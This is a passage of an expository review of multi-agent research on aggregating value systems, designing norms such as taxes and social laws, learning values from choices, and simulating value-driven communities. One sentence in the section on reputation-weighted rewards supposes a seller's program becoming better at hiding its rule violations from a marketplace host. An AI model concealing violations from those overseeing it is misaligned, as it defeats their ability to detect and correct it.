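Lera-Leri and colleagues tried this on 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large survey. They compared two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and took the share of a country's respondents who call religion important as its preference for religiosity. A consensus above 0.5 puts religiosity first. An extended version of the work, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, gives these results:

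| Weight of each country | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.548 | 0.580 |
| By population | 0.444 | 0.495 | 0.521 | 0.580 |

When countries are weighted by population, permissiveness ranks first in the European consensus at p = 2 and religiosity ranks first at p = 3, even though the survey answers are the same. The consensus on parenthood by same-sex couples also changes, from mild acceptance at p = 1 to mild rejection at p = ∞.

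At the p = ∞ end of the table, the weights disappear and the consensus is the midpoint between Georgia (0.94) and Czechia (0.22). The figures for the other 32 countries could change without moving it, as long as they stayed between those two. Calling this egalitarian is odd, although it does protect whoever is furthest from the rest. At the p = 1 end, with equal weights, there is no unique answer. Seventeen countries are at 0.48 or below and seventeen at 0.51 or above, so every figure between 0.48 and 0.51 fits equally well. The published 0.504 therefore doesn't establish that religiosity comes first.

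The 2024 paper also uses a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Residents divided 100 points among six policy options and explained their choices in writing. From these answers, earlier researchers had estimated which of five values each resident considered relevant to each option, and how each resident ranked the values. Lera-Leri and colleagues combined these estimates for 795 people.

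Neither extreme was informative here. At p = 1 the consensus was that no value is relevant to any option, because no link between a value and an option had majority support among residents. At p = ∞ every link came out at exactly 0.5 and all five values tied. The ordinary mean was much more useful. It showed, for instance, that 45 percent of residents connected leadership with the option in which the municipality takes charge, and that cost-effectiveness ranked first overall, ahead of nature and landscape.

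Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot how the consensus changes with p before choosing its value. This is sensible, but it also lets decision-makers see which p gives the result they already wanted. Fixing p before looking at the data would guard against that, but it risks a consensus as empty as the Dutch one at p = 1.

### Several agreements instead of one

A single consensus may not represent anyone's values. If half the residents want 18 degrees and half want 24, the mean of 21 suits neither group. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) therefore let a population divide into groups, each with its own agreement.

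In this method, every agent has a value system and a limit on how far it will concede. Agents start linked to others whose value systems are similar enough. At each step, an agent moves a little towards its neighbours' positions and a little back towards its own original one, and it moves least on the values it cares about most. Links break when two agents are further apart than either will tolerate, and new links form when agents come close enough. Eventually each connected group settles on one value system, without needing a central computer to hold every agent's data.

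Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied this to 876 participants from the same Dutch consultation. The number of groups depended heavily on how much the agents would concede:

| Limit on concessions | Groups in the Dutch data |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of the distances between participants | 45 |
| Median distance | 8 |
| Upper quarter | 3 |
| Largest distance | 1 |

They prefer the version with eight groups, which fits people nearly as well as the one with 45, where many groups have a single member. The eight groups have quite different priorities. For example, one ranks becoming the country's sustainable energy provider first and another ranks it last. In the European data, the median limit produced two groups. The more religious group was mostly Eastern European countries, plus Italy and Portugal, and the more permissive group was mostly Western European countries.

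People's value systems were closer to their group's agreement than to the single consensus of Lera-Leri and colleagues. This is partly guaranteed, because an agreement among fewer people nearly always fits them better, and a group of one fits perfectly. The comparison also used the newer method's own measure of distance, which the older method wasn't designed to minimise. The participants never said how much they would concede; the researchers set those limits from the distances in the data.

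Whether several agreements are useful depends on the decision. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could adopt different policies in different areas if like-minded residents live near each other. An assistant that serves people one at a time could follow the agreement of each user's group. But residents who share a heating controller need one temperature, so the groups only identify the parties to the negotiation.

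### Learning value systems from choices

All these methods require people's value systems as input, and surveys that reveal them are slow and expensive. A program could try to infer value systems from behaviour instead, but many different goals can account for the same behaviour, as Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*. For example, a driver may take the motorway because it is faster or because they think it is safer.

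A second paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by using comparisons. An agent compares two courses of action, judging which accords better with each value and then which it prefers overall. The program learns what the values mean from the judgments about single values, assuming that the meaning is roughly the same for everyone. It learns how much weight each agent gives to each value from the overall preferences.

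The program repeatedly assigns each agent to the group whose weights best predict its choices, then adjusts the weights and the meanings to improve the predictions. At the same time, it uses reinforcement learning to work out how an agent with each group's weights should behave. It then asks the agents about new courses of action found during this training, so that it doesn't depend entirely on the original examples. The method favours groups whose preferences differ, which discourages redundant groups.

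Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this in two simulations, one with 15 firefighters who weighed professional practice against saving lives at all costs, and one with 28 drivers who weighed reaching their destination against pedestrians' safety and a comfortable ride. Using its groups, the program correctly predicted about 97 percent of the firefighters' overall preferences in comparisons it hadn't seen, compared with 92 percent for the best existing method. For the drivers, the figures were 91 and 89 percent. The experimenters had created five value systems for the firefighters and fourteen for the drivers, but the program usually found four groups of firefighters and four to six groups of drivers.

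The improvement is clearer in how well the program learned the values themselves. It matched the firefighters' judgements of professionalism 97 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the existing method. Comfort in the car was the hardest value to learn, at 75 percent. The learned behaviour was generally slightly short of the best possible for each group, and it was sometimes identical for two groups with different preferences.

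These conditions were favourable because the experimenters generated every agent from a fixed set of weights, the form the program looks for, and all the agents in a setting shared one meaning for each value. Real people fit these assumptions less well. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues defend the assumption of a shared meaning by pointing to fields such as medicine, where there is near-agreement. But the two uHelp communities disagreed about what fairness is, not only about how much it matters. A program that assumed one meaning of fairness for both would misrepresent at least one of them, however many groups it could form.

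## Choosing the rules of a system so that they serve a value

Once a group has agreed which values matter, someone has to turn them into rules. The host of a platform can do this without access to the agents' programs. Researchers first designed such rules for robots, initially only to keep them from getting in each other's way.

### Traffic laws for robots

A project at Stanford planned to put about a hundred mobile robots in a new building, with members of the department each programming their own. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, used such cases to ask how independently written programs could share a space. No programmer could foresee every encounter, and robots that negotiated at every step would get little else done. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore proposed social laws, which every programmer follows and can expect the others to follow.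 For instance, if all robots keep to the right of a path, they never meet head-on and don't need to negotiate.

In their formal model, a social law is a list of prohibitions, each pairing an action with the conditions under which no agent may take it. A law against all movement would prevent collisions but also stop the robots from doing their jobs. A useful law also has to guarantee that each robot can get from any important state to any other, whatever the others do within the law. A stricter law makes the other robots more predictable but leaves each robot fewer options.

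Shoham and Tennenholtz illustrate this with robots on a grid of n rows and n columns. Their simplest law sends every robot along the same winding route through all the cells. The robots never collide and don't need sensors, but on a grid of 100 by 100 a robot may have to make 9,999 moves to reach the cell just behind it. A better law lays a network of one-way streets over the grid and gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrives first. It requires robots that can detect their neighbours. On a large grid with few robots for its size, a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes about t + 2n. A trip of n steps therefore takes about three times as long as on an empty grid, but each robot can still plan its own errands.

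They also asked whether a computer could find useful laws automatically. In general the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, although some restricted versions are easier. There may also be several useful laws, and Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, propose minimality and simplicity as criteria for choosing among them.

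*Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* treats norms as constraints that mark out acceptable behaviour, and values as quantities to increase within those limits. A rule against robots colliding fits the first description, because they either collide or they don't, while equality fits the second, because a society can be more or less equal. The paper warns that the constraints may exclude some very good behaviour, and that norms may fail to promote the values they are meant to serve. To avoid the second problem, a designer needs a way to measure how well a norm serves a value.

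### Scoring a norm by what it changes

Sierra and colleagues treat alignment as a property of norms. Their measure builds on their graded preferences between states, which run from −1 to 1. A norm changes which states follow from an action. Under a 20 percent income tax, for example, receiving a salary leads to a state in which the worker has only 80 percent of it. The degree of alignment of a norm with a value is the average preference for each step in the world that the norm creates:

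alignment = (sum of the preferences for every step of every sampled path) ÷ (x × l)

A path is one possible sequence of events, x is the number of paths, and l is the number of steps in each. Most systems have too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues sample them at random. A positive score means the norm tends to lead to states the agent prefers. The score is for one agent, and a group's score depends on how the designer combines its members' preferences.

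The formula measures change, so a norm gets no credit for preserving a good situation. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, restate the measure for Markov decision processes, a standard model of decisions made in steps, and apply it to a self-driving car. A norm of always driving slowly keeps the car safe, so the car's preference never changes and the norm scores 0 for safety. A norm of driving fast when it is safe scores about −0.22, because it can lead to an unsafe state and then an accident. This ranking is sensible, but a norm under which a crashed car stays crashed would also score 0.

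Barez and Torr acknowledge that they haven't tested the measure on real data, and that it counts all paths as equally likely. In their example, a safe car that drives fast becomes unsafe with a probability of 0.8, but the average doesn't take this probability into account. Sierra and colleagues also count all paths as equally likely, and this matters a great deal in their main example.

### Taxing the prisoner's dilemma

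That example is the prisoner's dilemma the two farms face over their groundwater. Sierra and colleagues compare no tax with two kinds of tax on each round's gains. A fixed tax takes one third of any gain. An incremental tax takes nothing from a gain of 0 or 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6, and takes 5 from a gain of 9. The table shows what the farmers keep, with North's figure first.

| | No tax | One-third tax | Incremental tax |
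|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Only South defects | 0, 9 | 0, 6 | 0, 4 |
| Both defect | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

The value is equality. In the strictest of four versions, inequality is the gap between the two farmers' accumulated gains divided by the larger gain. The score for a step is the fall in inequality. Suppose each farmer has 6 so far, and in the next season only South defects. Without a tax, they end up with 6 and 15, so inequality rises from 0 to 9/15 and the step scores −0.6. Under the one-third tax, they end up with 6 and 12, and the step scores −0.5. Under the incremental tax, they end up with 6 and 10, and it scores −0.4.

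Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 paths of ten rounds. When one player always took the same action and the other chose at random, the incremental tax was the norm best aligned with strict equality. When both chose at random, no norm was better aligned than the rest. Under two milder definitions of equality, which balance equality against the agent's own gain, the norms usually did not differ in alignment. Under the last definition, which considers only the agent's own gain, a tax was never better aligned than no tax.

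The incremental tax looks much worse once the farmers' incentives are considered. Mutual cooperation now earns each farmer 3, the same as mutual defection, so they no longer gain by cooperating with each other. Each farmer still does better by defecting, earning 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 3 instead of 0 if the other defects. The one-third tax reduces every payoff but leaves the original dilemma in place.

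The equality score can detect little of this, as a different tax shows. Suppose the authority takes 5 from a gain of 9 and leaves smaller gains alone. If both farmers start with 6, every outcome of the next season gets the same equality score as under the incremental tax. But each farmer now gains 6 from mutual cooperation, while a lone defector keeps only 4. Cooperating is therefore a program's best response to a neighbour that cooperates, so the social dilemma has become a coordination problem.

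Sierra and colleagues say they made the players' choices random because strategy was not their focus. Their ranking of the taxes therefore applies to players who ignore their own payoffs. A designer who used it to regulate self-interested agents could choose a tax that makes cooperation pointless.

### Searching for the best tax rules

A designer could let a computer search a whole range of taxes instead of comparing only three. Montes and Sierra do this for a simulated society of 200 agents, whose initial wealth is spread evenly between 0 and 100. Ten agents always try to evade tax. In each round the agents pay into a common fund, the fund grows by 5 percent, and the authority pays it all out again. The program also sorts the agents by wealth into five groups of 40.

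Four norms govern the society:

- **Tax rates:** the share of its wealth that each agent pays, with a separate rate for each of the five groups.
- **Redistribution:** the share of the fund that goes to each group, which its members divide equally.
- **Detection:** the chance of catching an evader in any round, which cannot exceed one half.
- **Fine:** the extra amount that an evader pays on top of the tax when caught.

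Together these norms contain twelve numbers for the search to fix.

The designer then has to define the values. Montes and Sierra measure equality with the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everybody has the same wealth, to 1, when one person has everything. Their equality score is 1 − 2 × Gini, so it runs from 1 to −1. They take fairness to mean that evaders should end up poor. If P is the proportion of evaders in the poorest group, the fairness score is 2P − 1.

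They also depart from the earlier formula by scoring only the final state, after ten rounds, and averaging this score over 500 simulated runs. This matters less for strict equality in the taxed dilemma, because the changes along a path cancel out under the earlier formula, leaving only the inequality at the start minus the inequality at the end. Scoring the final state gives credit to a norm that keeps a good situation good. But it ignores the rounds before it, so ten rounds of hardship that end in equality would score as well as ten comfortable rounds with the same outcome.

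The search uses a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates breeding:

1. The program creates 100 normative systems with random numbers.
2. It simulates the society under each of them and calculates the alignment score.
3. It draws two systems at random and keeps the better one as a parent, then finds a second parent in the same way.
4. It blends the parents' numbers to produce new systems, until it has enough to replace the old ones.
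5. It carries over the five best old systems in place of the five worst new ones, so that the best score never falls.
6. It repeats the process until a system scores above 0.9, or until further rounds stop helping.

The best system for equality scored 0.95 and the best for fairness scored 0.93. Montes and Sierra call these optimal, although their search stopped once a score passed 0.9 and may have missed better systems. They also searched for a system that serves both values, multiplying the two scores so that it had to do well on both. The best result was 0.66. Without any rules, the scores would have been 0.34 for equality, −0.59 for fairness and −0.22 for the two combined.

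Under the equality rules, all five groups pay between 20 and 35 percent of their wealth, so richer agents contribute more, and most groups get similar shares of the fund back. The fairness rules catch evaders about as often and fine them slightly less. But they take 72 percent from the second-richest group and 66 percent from the richest, where evaders who escape detection tend to be, and give the largest share of the fund to the middle group. The poorest group pays 1 percent and receives 2 percent of the fund, so agents who fall into it have little chance of getting out.

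This achieves the goal as the designer wrote it, since more than 96 percent of the evaders end up in the poorest group. But that group has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 of the agents trapped in it paid their taxes, and the fairness score doesn't count them. Montes and Sierra note that these rules impoverish many law-abiding agents.

The equality rules have the opposite defect. They leave the agents with very similar wealth, but most of the evaders end up the richest. Ten slightly richer agents out of 200 hardly affect the Gini index, and the equality score doesn't measure how anyone became rich. Many people who say they want an equal society would object to this result, but the designer would notice it only by looking at something the score leaves out.

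### What each norm contributes, and which values clash

Montes and Sierra offer two tools for examining rules that a search has found. One divides the credit for the result among the four norms using the Shapley value, which game theorists developed for sharing out the earnings of a group whose members contribute unequally. The calculation starts from a baseline with no taxes, no detection, no fines and equal shares of the fund, then adds the norms one at a time. It records how much each norm changes the score when it is added and averages that change over all 24 possible orders.

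| Norm | Equality rules | Fairness rules | Rules for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| **Improvement on the baseline** | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.88 |

The contributions in each column should add up to the improvement on the baseline. They do in the first two columns, but those in the last column add up to only 0.83, a shortfall too large to be due to rounding.

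Redistribution contributes about as much to fairness as detection or fines do, even though only detection and fines target evaders. A designer relying on intuition could easily miss this.

Some of the low figures, however, don't mean that a norm is unimportant. Redistribution gets only 0.03 for equality because the baseline already shares the fund equally and the equality rules stay close to that. The 0.00 for tax rates in the last column doesn't necessarily mean that they have no effect. Montes and Sierra prove that a norm with a Shapley value of zero has no effect if adding a norm never lowers the score, but they found that this condition held only for the equality rules. In the rules for both values, the tax rates may help in some combinations and do harm in others.

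The other tool measures whether values are compatible under a given set of rules. Values are compatible to degree d if the rules score at least d on every one of them. This makes it easy to see what a search for one value does to another:

| Target of the search | Equality score | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Both scores multiplied | 0.71 | 0.88 |
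| Highest possible lower score | 0.74 | 0.74 |

For the last row, Montes and Sierra searched for the rules that make the lower of the two scores as high as possible. The lower score rose from 0.71 to 0.74, which they admit is a small improvement, while fairness fell from 0.88 to 0.74. Compatibility can't show whether this trade-off is good, because that depends on how much the people concerned care about each value.

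### Judging the norms in advance

The search requires a simulation that the designer trusts. *Value-aligned AI*, by Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, describes methods that don't need one. The decision-maker lists candidate norms and says how much each promotes or demotes each value. The program then selects the best set in which no norm contradicts another or repeats what a broader norm already covers.

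Their example is border control at an airport. A norm that requires passengers to show their passports supports safety, while one that lets them cross freely supports free movement. (The published text swaps these two values, apparently by mistake.) The choice between the norms depends on which value the society ranks higher.

In the numerical version of the method, more important values have higher utilities, and a norm's utility increases with the values it promotes. The program chooses the permissible set of norms with the highest total utility. A forerunner, *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017), also gives each norm a cost and limits the total cost to a fixed budget.

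Serramia and colleagues have come to criticize this approach. The degrees of support are hard to determine and can introduce bias. Adding utilities also lets several "mediocre norms" outweigh one that promotes the most important value. Suppose safety has a utility of 5 and convenience has a utility of 2. A rule that staff must search every bag scores 5, while three rules that speed passengers through score 6 together. If these three rules are incompatible with the search rule, the program drops the search rule, even though the society puts safety first.

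They now prefer a method in which the program ranks norms by the values they promote, then ranks sets of norms by comparing their most preferred members first. The search rule would now be chosen over any number of rules for convenience. This solves the problem of mediocre norms, but a rule that adds very little safety could be chosen over several that would save every passenger an hour, unless the labels distinguish slight support from strong support, as Serramia and colleagues allow.

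Montes and Sierra argue that a norm's support for a value has to be measured by what the norm brings about, rather than taken as given. Their own tax society supports this well, because its norms depend on each other. A fine has no effect if the authority never catches anyone, and detection achieves more when the fine is high. Adding a fixed number for the fine to a fixed number for detection therefore can't represent their combined effect.

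Still, a simulation also contains judgements. Montes and Sierra decided that evaders never reform, that money in the fund grows by 5 percent and that fairness means poverty for evaders. Such assumptions may be harder to find than the numbers in Serramia's method, which a critic can point to directly. Serramia's method also suits rules that nobody knows how to simulate. For a law on officials' meetings, an informed judgement about transparency may be the best evidence available.

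### Rules for groups with different values

In the tax society of Montes and Sierra, the designer chooses the values and the resulting rules apply to every agent. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) adapts this society so that different parties hold different values. The government wants equality. Of the five wealth groups, the richest wants the largest possible share of all wealth, the second-richest wants most of the gains from redistribution, the middle group wants tax evaders to end up poor, and the poorest wants a low tax rate. The second-poorest group has no values and represents citizens without a particular position.

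Riad and colleagues treat all five values as separate goals and don't combine them into one score. Their program looks for a Pareto front, the set of solutions where improving one goal would worsen another. They compared four evolutionary algorithms for finding it. NSGA-II did best overall with two values and MOEA/DD did best with five, so the choice of algorithm also affects which compromises a designer sees.

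In the most equal solution they found, the equality score is 0.9996 and the richest fifth own 20 percent of the wealth, as they would in a perfectly equal society. In the solution that is best for the richest group, that group owns 99.9 percent and the equality score falls to −0.60. Both are on the Pareto front, because moving from either to the other makes somebody worse off by their own standard. Riad and colleagues leave the choice between such solutions to the decision-maker.

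Their results for equality and fairness alone differ from those of Montes and Sierra. When Riad and colleagues put fairness first, equality stayed at 0.9999, compared with 0.60 in the earlier study. They explain that there are few evaders, so making them poor barely changes the overall distribution. A search for fairness alone ignores equality, whereas a search for both can favour rules that harm only the evaders. The conflict in the earlier study may therefore be partly due to its search method.

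The fairness figures in the newer study can't be right as they stand, because they reach 7 and the formula that Riad and colleagues give for fairness has a maximum of 1. The comparison is suggestive at best until someone explains what those figures measure.

Agents also differ only in limited ways, because values belong to wealth groups rather than individuals. An agent who moves from the poorest group to the middle one immediately stops caring about low taxes for the poor and starts caring about tax evaders. Real people may change their views as they become richer, but probably more gradually.

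### Norms for agents that adapt

Both tax models assume that evaders keep evading and everybody else keeps paying, whatever the rules, so fines transfer money but don't deter evasion. Montes and Sierra assumed this to keep the example simple, and they expect the best rules to depend on how the agents make decisions.

The rules found for both values together tax the second-poorest group at 79 percent and catch 31 percent of evaders in each round. An evader from that group who is caught loses everything, because the tax and the fine together exceed its wealth, while one who escapes pays nothing. Evasion therefore costs an agent in this group an average of 31 percent of its wealth in that round, while paying the tax costs 79 percent. Agents who could work this out would have a strong reason to stop paying, and the score of 0.66 would no longer apply.

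A designer who expects agents to adapt has to predict how they will behave under each possible set of rules and choose the rules whose predicted results are best. Mathematicians call this nested problem bilevel optimisation. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to independent agents, with the designer as a leader who sets incentives and the agents as followers who respond to them. It also discusses an earlier method, by Ratliff and Fiez, for a designer who lacks some of the agents' private information and adjusts the incentives over time.

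In the farm example, if both programs look after their own farmer's payoff for a single season, they defect with no tax, with the one-third tax and with the incremental tax. The farmers' gains are equal in all three cases, so strict equality gives each norm a score of 0 and the incremental tax loses its advantage. Under the tax that takes 5 only from a gain of 9, the programs could settle on either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Both outcomes give the farmers equal gains, but each farmer gets 6 from cooperation and 3 from defection. To prefer cooperation, the designer needs another value, such as the farmers' total income, and also needs a way to get the programs to cooperate. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* cites recent algorithms for a related difficulty, in which the inner problem has several equally good solutions.

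Agents may also come and go after the designer has finished. Montes and Sierra (2021) distinguish off-line design, which fixes the norms in advance, from on-line design, which revises them while the system runs. Their method is off-line. An on-line system can include a "norm engine", a program that detects conflicts between agents and changes the rules in response. On-line design suits an open marketplace better, but agents have to keep up with the changing rules.

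Another approach is to look for rules that agents have no reason to abandon. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2017) compares norms by the average payoff of the agents who use them and selects those that are evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few agents with a different norm can't displace them. Norms selected this way are durable but may still serve the wrong value.

A designer who also controls how agents learn can make norms part of their training. *HAVA* (Varys, 2025) gives a reinforcement-learning agent a reputation based on how well it has complied with norms, and weights its rewards by that reputation. An agent with a bad record therefore gains less from doing its task well. The norms include written ones, such as traffic laws, and unwritten ones that a neural network has learned. Varys tested the method in two experiments, one of them a traffic problem, and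 found that using both kinds of norm together worked better than using either alone.

This gives the agent an incentive to comply while it is learning, which the fixed agents in the tax society never had. But it requires control over the agent's rewards, and the host of a marketplace can't retrain other people's programs. The host could instead lower the profits of sellers with a poor record by showing them to fewer customers. A seller's program might then become more honest or merely better at hiding its violations, depending on how well the host could detect them.

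## Simulating communities whose members hold values

In Montes and Sierra's tax society, only the designer has values. Real citizens, however, judge a policy by their own values, which affects whether they comply. Perello-Moragues and Noriega (2019), in *A Playground for the Value Alignment Problem*, therefore propose simulated public policy as a test bed for value alignment. They want it to be a standard problem on which researchers can compare methods, as chess and robot football have been for other parts of AI.

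### Public policy as a test bed

In their scheme, a policy has ends and means. The ends are the improvements policy-makers want, and indicators measure whether they happen. The means work through instruments, such as tariffs or bans. Policy-makers choose all of these according to their values, and simulated citizens respond according to their own. Researchers can therefore use one model to study both how to put values into rules and how to put them into individuals.

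*The Use of Agent-based Simulation of Public Policy Design* (Noriega and Plaza, 2022) applies this to a city's water supply. A city that values sustainability first needs a measurable goal, such as a 15 percent cut in domestic water use over five years. It then picks instruments, which can make actions possible or impossible, encourage or discourage them, or provide information. Suppose it subsidises water-saving devices. A simulated household installs one only if it has the opportunity, capability and motivation. A household's values affect its motivation, so one that cares nothing for sustainability may still take the subsidy to save money.

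Noriega and Plaza judge the result by three criteria. Effectiveness is how far the policy achieves its agreed goals, adequacy concerns the side effects of its instruments, and acceptance is how well it fits the values of the people involved. A steep water tariff might meet the 15 percent target but fail on adequacy and acceptance if poor families could no longer afford to wash.

### Farmers, a river and two policies

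In *Using Agent-Based Simulation to understand the role of values in policy-making*, Perello-Moragues and Noriega built what they call a toy model. Farmers share a river in a valley made of two sloping planes, with a flowmeter where the water leaves. The simulation covers thirty years. Each month it rains, and the farmers draw whatever water their crops need beyond what the soil provides. Each year they harvest and sell their crops and assess whether they are happy.

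Every farmer is either a productivist or an environmentalist. Productivists care about money and about having enough water for their crops. Environmentalists care about the volume of water in the river and, to a lesser extent, about money. Happiness is a yes-or-no state that depends on these concerns, and it affects what farmers do:

- Happy farmers keep to the water limit.
- Unhappy productivists sometimes ignore the limit if they are short of money. If they have enough money, they enlarge their farms, provided the policy allows it.
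- Environmentalists always keep to the limit. Once they have enough money, they draw only half the water their crops demand.

Two factions of policy-makers each propose a policy. Both want farming to continue, but they disagree about almost everything else.

| | Growth policy | Conservation policy |
|---|---|---|
| Stated values | Productivity and wealth | Conservation and fairness |
| Water limit per hectare per year | 10,000 m³ | 1,000 m³ |
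| Enlarging farms | Allowed | Banned |
| Order of irrigation | By distance | By money |
| Main indicator | Average money per farmer | Monthly flow of the river |

Spread over a field, the first limit amounts to a metre of water a year and the second to ten centimetres.

Perello-Moragues and Noriega first tried both policies on a population with equal numbers of each kind of farmer. Average wealth rose faster under the growth policy, but the river repeatedly fell below the recommended environmental minimum. Wealth varied less between farmers under the conservation policy. Because the policies differ in three instruments, the comparison doesn't show which one caused these differences.

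Fairness is one of the conservation policy's stated values, but its main indicator measures only the river. The policy instrument most closely connected with fairness is the order in which farmers irrigate, but the published description doesn't specify whether the richest or the poorest goes first. The narrower spread of wealth might be a sign of fairness or might just reflect slower growth.

A second experiment measured how many farmers were happy under the growth policy as the mix of farmers changed. Happiness generally rose with the share of productivists, whose values the policy matches. The exception was a valley with no productivists, where nearly half of the farmers were happy because they left water in the river even though the policy let them take it. When productivists joined them, water use rose and the environmentalists became unhappy.

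The modellers also varied the water limit. A population of environmentalists was completely happy with the conservation policy's strict limit. A population of productivists preferred loose limits but never became completely happy, because they all enlarged their farms until the river could not supply enough water. Although the growth policy matched every productivist's values, it left some of them dissatisfied, much as the two irrigation programs did when they pumped without limit.

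Factions could use such simulations to negotiate. In one example, they have already agreed to allow larger farms and to have farmers irrigate in order of wealth. They compare the river's flow and the farmers' wealth after thirty years under different water limits. The factions make the choice themselves, whereas the search for optimal tax rules returned a single best-scoring system.

### Values and norms in the ultimatum game

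The irrigation model rests on an assumption about how values affect behaviour. Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, tested such assumptions against data on people playing the ultimatum game, in which a proposer demands part of a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people sometimes reject offers as high as 40 percent of the sum.

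Mercuur and colleagues simulated 16 proposers and 16 responders, who met a different partner each round, and compared four models of how they decide. The data came from five earlier studies and contained 5,950 demands and replies, with the sum to be split set at 1,000.

In the first model, self-interested agents learn by trial and error which demands, or which limits on acceptable demands, have earned them the most. In the second, agents weigh wealth against fairness. Wealth is better satisfied the more money an agent gets, while fairness is best satisfied by an equal split. The agent picks the demand with the highest utility:

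utility = −(weight of wealth) ÷ (satisfaction of wealth + c) − (weight of fairness) ÷ (satisfaction of fairness + c)

The two weights add up to 2, and both satisfactions range from 0 to 1. If the constant c is 0.5, as in a later version of the model, an agent with equal weights demands 525, and one that weights wealth three times as heavily as fairness demands 743. Responders use the same formula and treat a rejection as perfectly fair but worth no money, so a responder with equal weights rejects offers below about 174.

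In the third model, agents follow what they take to be the norm. Responders reject any demand above the average of those they have seen. Proposers demand the midpoint between the lowest demand they have seen rejected and the highest they have seen accepted. The fourth model mixes agents from the second and third models.

Mercuur and colleagues let behaviour settle and compared it with the first round of human play:

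| | Average demand | Demands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| People | 562 | 81% |
| Self-interested learners | 551 | 60% |
| Agents with values | 561 | 82% |
| Agents with norms | 494 | 50% |

The learners made realistic demands only because responders rejected far more often than people do. Responders with norms also rejected too often, because they turned down above-average demands, which make up roughly half of all demands. Changing the starting conditions could make the norm-followers' demands match people's, but never their demands and acceptance rate together. Mixed populations matched both only when they contained few norm-followers.

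Norms were more useful than values for explaining how behaviour changes. Over ten rounds, people's demands rose slightly, while their acceptance rate fell a little and then recovered. Agents with values never changed their behaviour. Agents with norms matched the rise in demands but accepted fewer demands than people did. With about 10 norm-followers among the 32 agents, most of the simulated figures fell within the 95 percent confidence interval for human play, although no mix of the two agent types reproduced the late recovery in acceptance. Mercuur and colleagues conclude that values keep behaviour stable, while norms allow it to move towards or away from human behaviour.

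The close match for agents with values is less impressive because the modellers tried about 80,000 combinations of two settings, the average preference for wealth over fairness and its spread, and kept the one that best fitted the human data. They had also chosen the utility formula from three candidates because it could produce a realistic range of demands. Values can therefore account for first-round play, but something else might account for it equally well. Mercuur and colleagues suggest checking the settings against independent data on people's values and interviewing players about their reasons.

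### One act, many motives

If people act on both values and norms, an observer who sees only their actions may confuse the two. An assistant that learned a woman's values from her working hours, for instance, might conclude that she loves her job when she is only copying her colleagues. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, studied this problem with a simulated proposer that combines both motives:

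demand = w × (demand favoured by its values) + (1 − w) × (demand it takes to be the norm)

Suppose the replies so far imply a norm of 500 and the proposer demands 600. It may be following only its values, which favour 600, or it may be giving equal weight to the norm and to values that favour 700. A change in the norm can distinguish these explanations. If later replies move the norm to 560, the proposer will still demand 600 under the first explanation but will demand 630 under the second.

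The observer in the experiment knew this formula and had to find the weight w and how much more the proposer valued wealth than fairness. It tried about 19,000 combinations of the two. When it had seen four rounds or fewer, an average of 69 combinations fitted equally well. More rounds helped, but even then it found a unique answer in only about 60 percent of cases.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried two ways of resolving the remaining cases. In one, the observer played extra rounds as the responder, accepting or rejecting demands so as to vary the norm. In the other, it asked hypothetical questions, such as what the proposer would demand next if its opponent had rejected an earlier demand instead of accepting it. These were the results after ten observed rounds:

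| Method | Cases with a unique answer | Average number of extra interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 57% | None |
| Extra rounds | 87% | 8.2 |
| Hypothetical questions | 84% | 1.8 |

An observer therefore needs enough observations from varied circumstances. Hypothetical questions are efficient, but a real person may struggle to recall an earlier round and imagine it going differently.

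These conditions were also easy. The observer knew exactly how the proposer made decisions, only two values and one norm were involved, and the proposer's values never changed. An observer of real people would have to guess how they make decisions as well as what they value. And if someone gives no weight to their own values, an observer can't learn those values by watching them.

### Agents that count others as part of themselves

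A modeller can also make simulated people considerate by changing whose gains they count as their own. *AI and the Sense of Self* (2022) gives each agent an "elastic" sense of self. The agent has an identity set, which contains itself and whatever else it identifies with, and a distance d to each member of the set. It also has a transcendence level γ, from 0 to 1, which determines how strongly it identifies with others. One unit of self is shared out among the members:

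share of a member = γᵈ ÷ (sum of γᵈ over the whole identity set)

The agent is at distance 0 from itself. It calculates the value of an outcome by multiplying each member's payoff by that member's share and adding the results.

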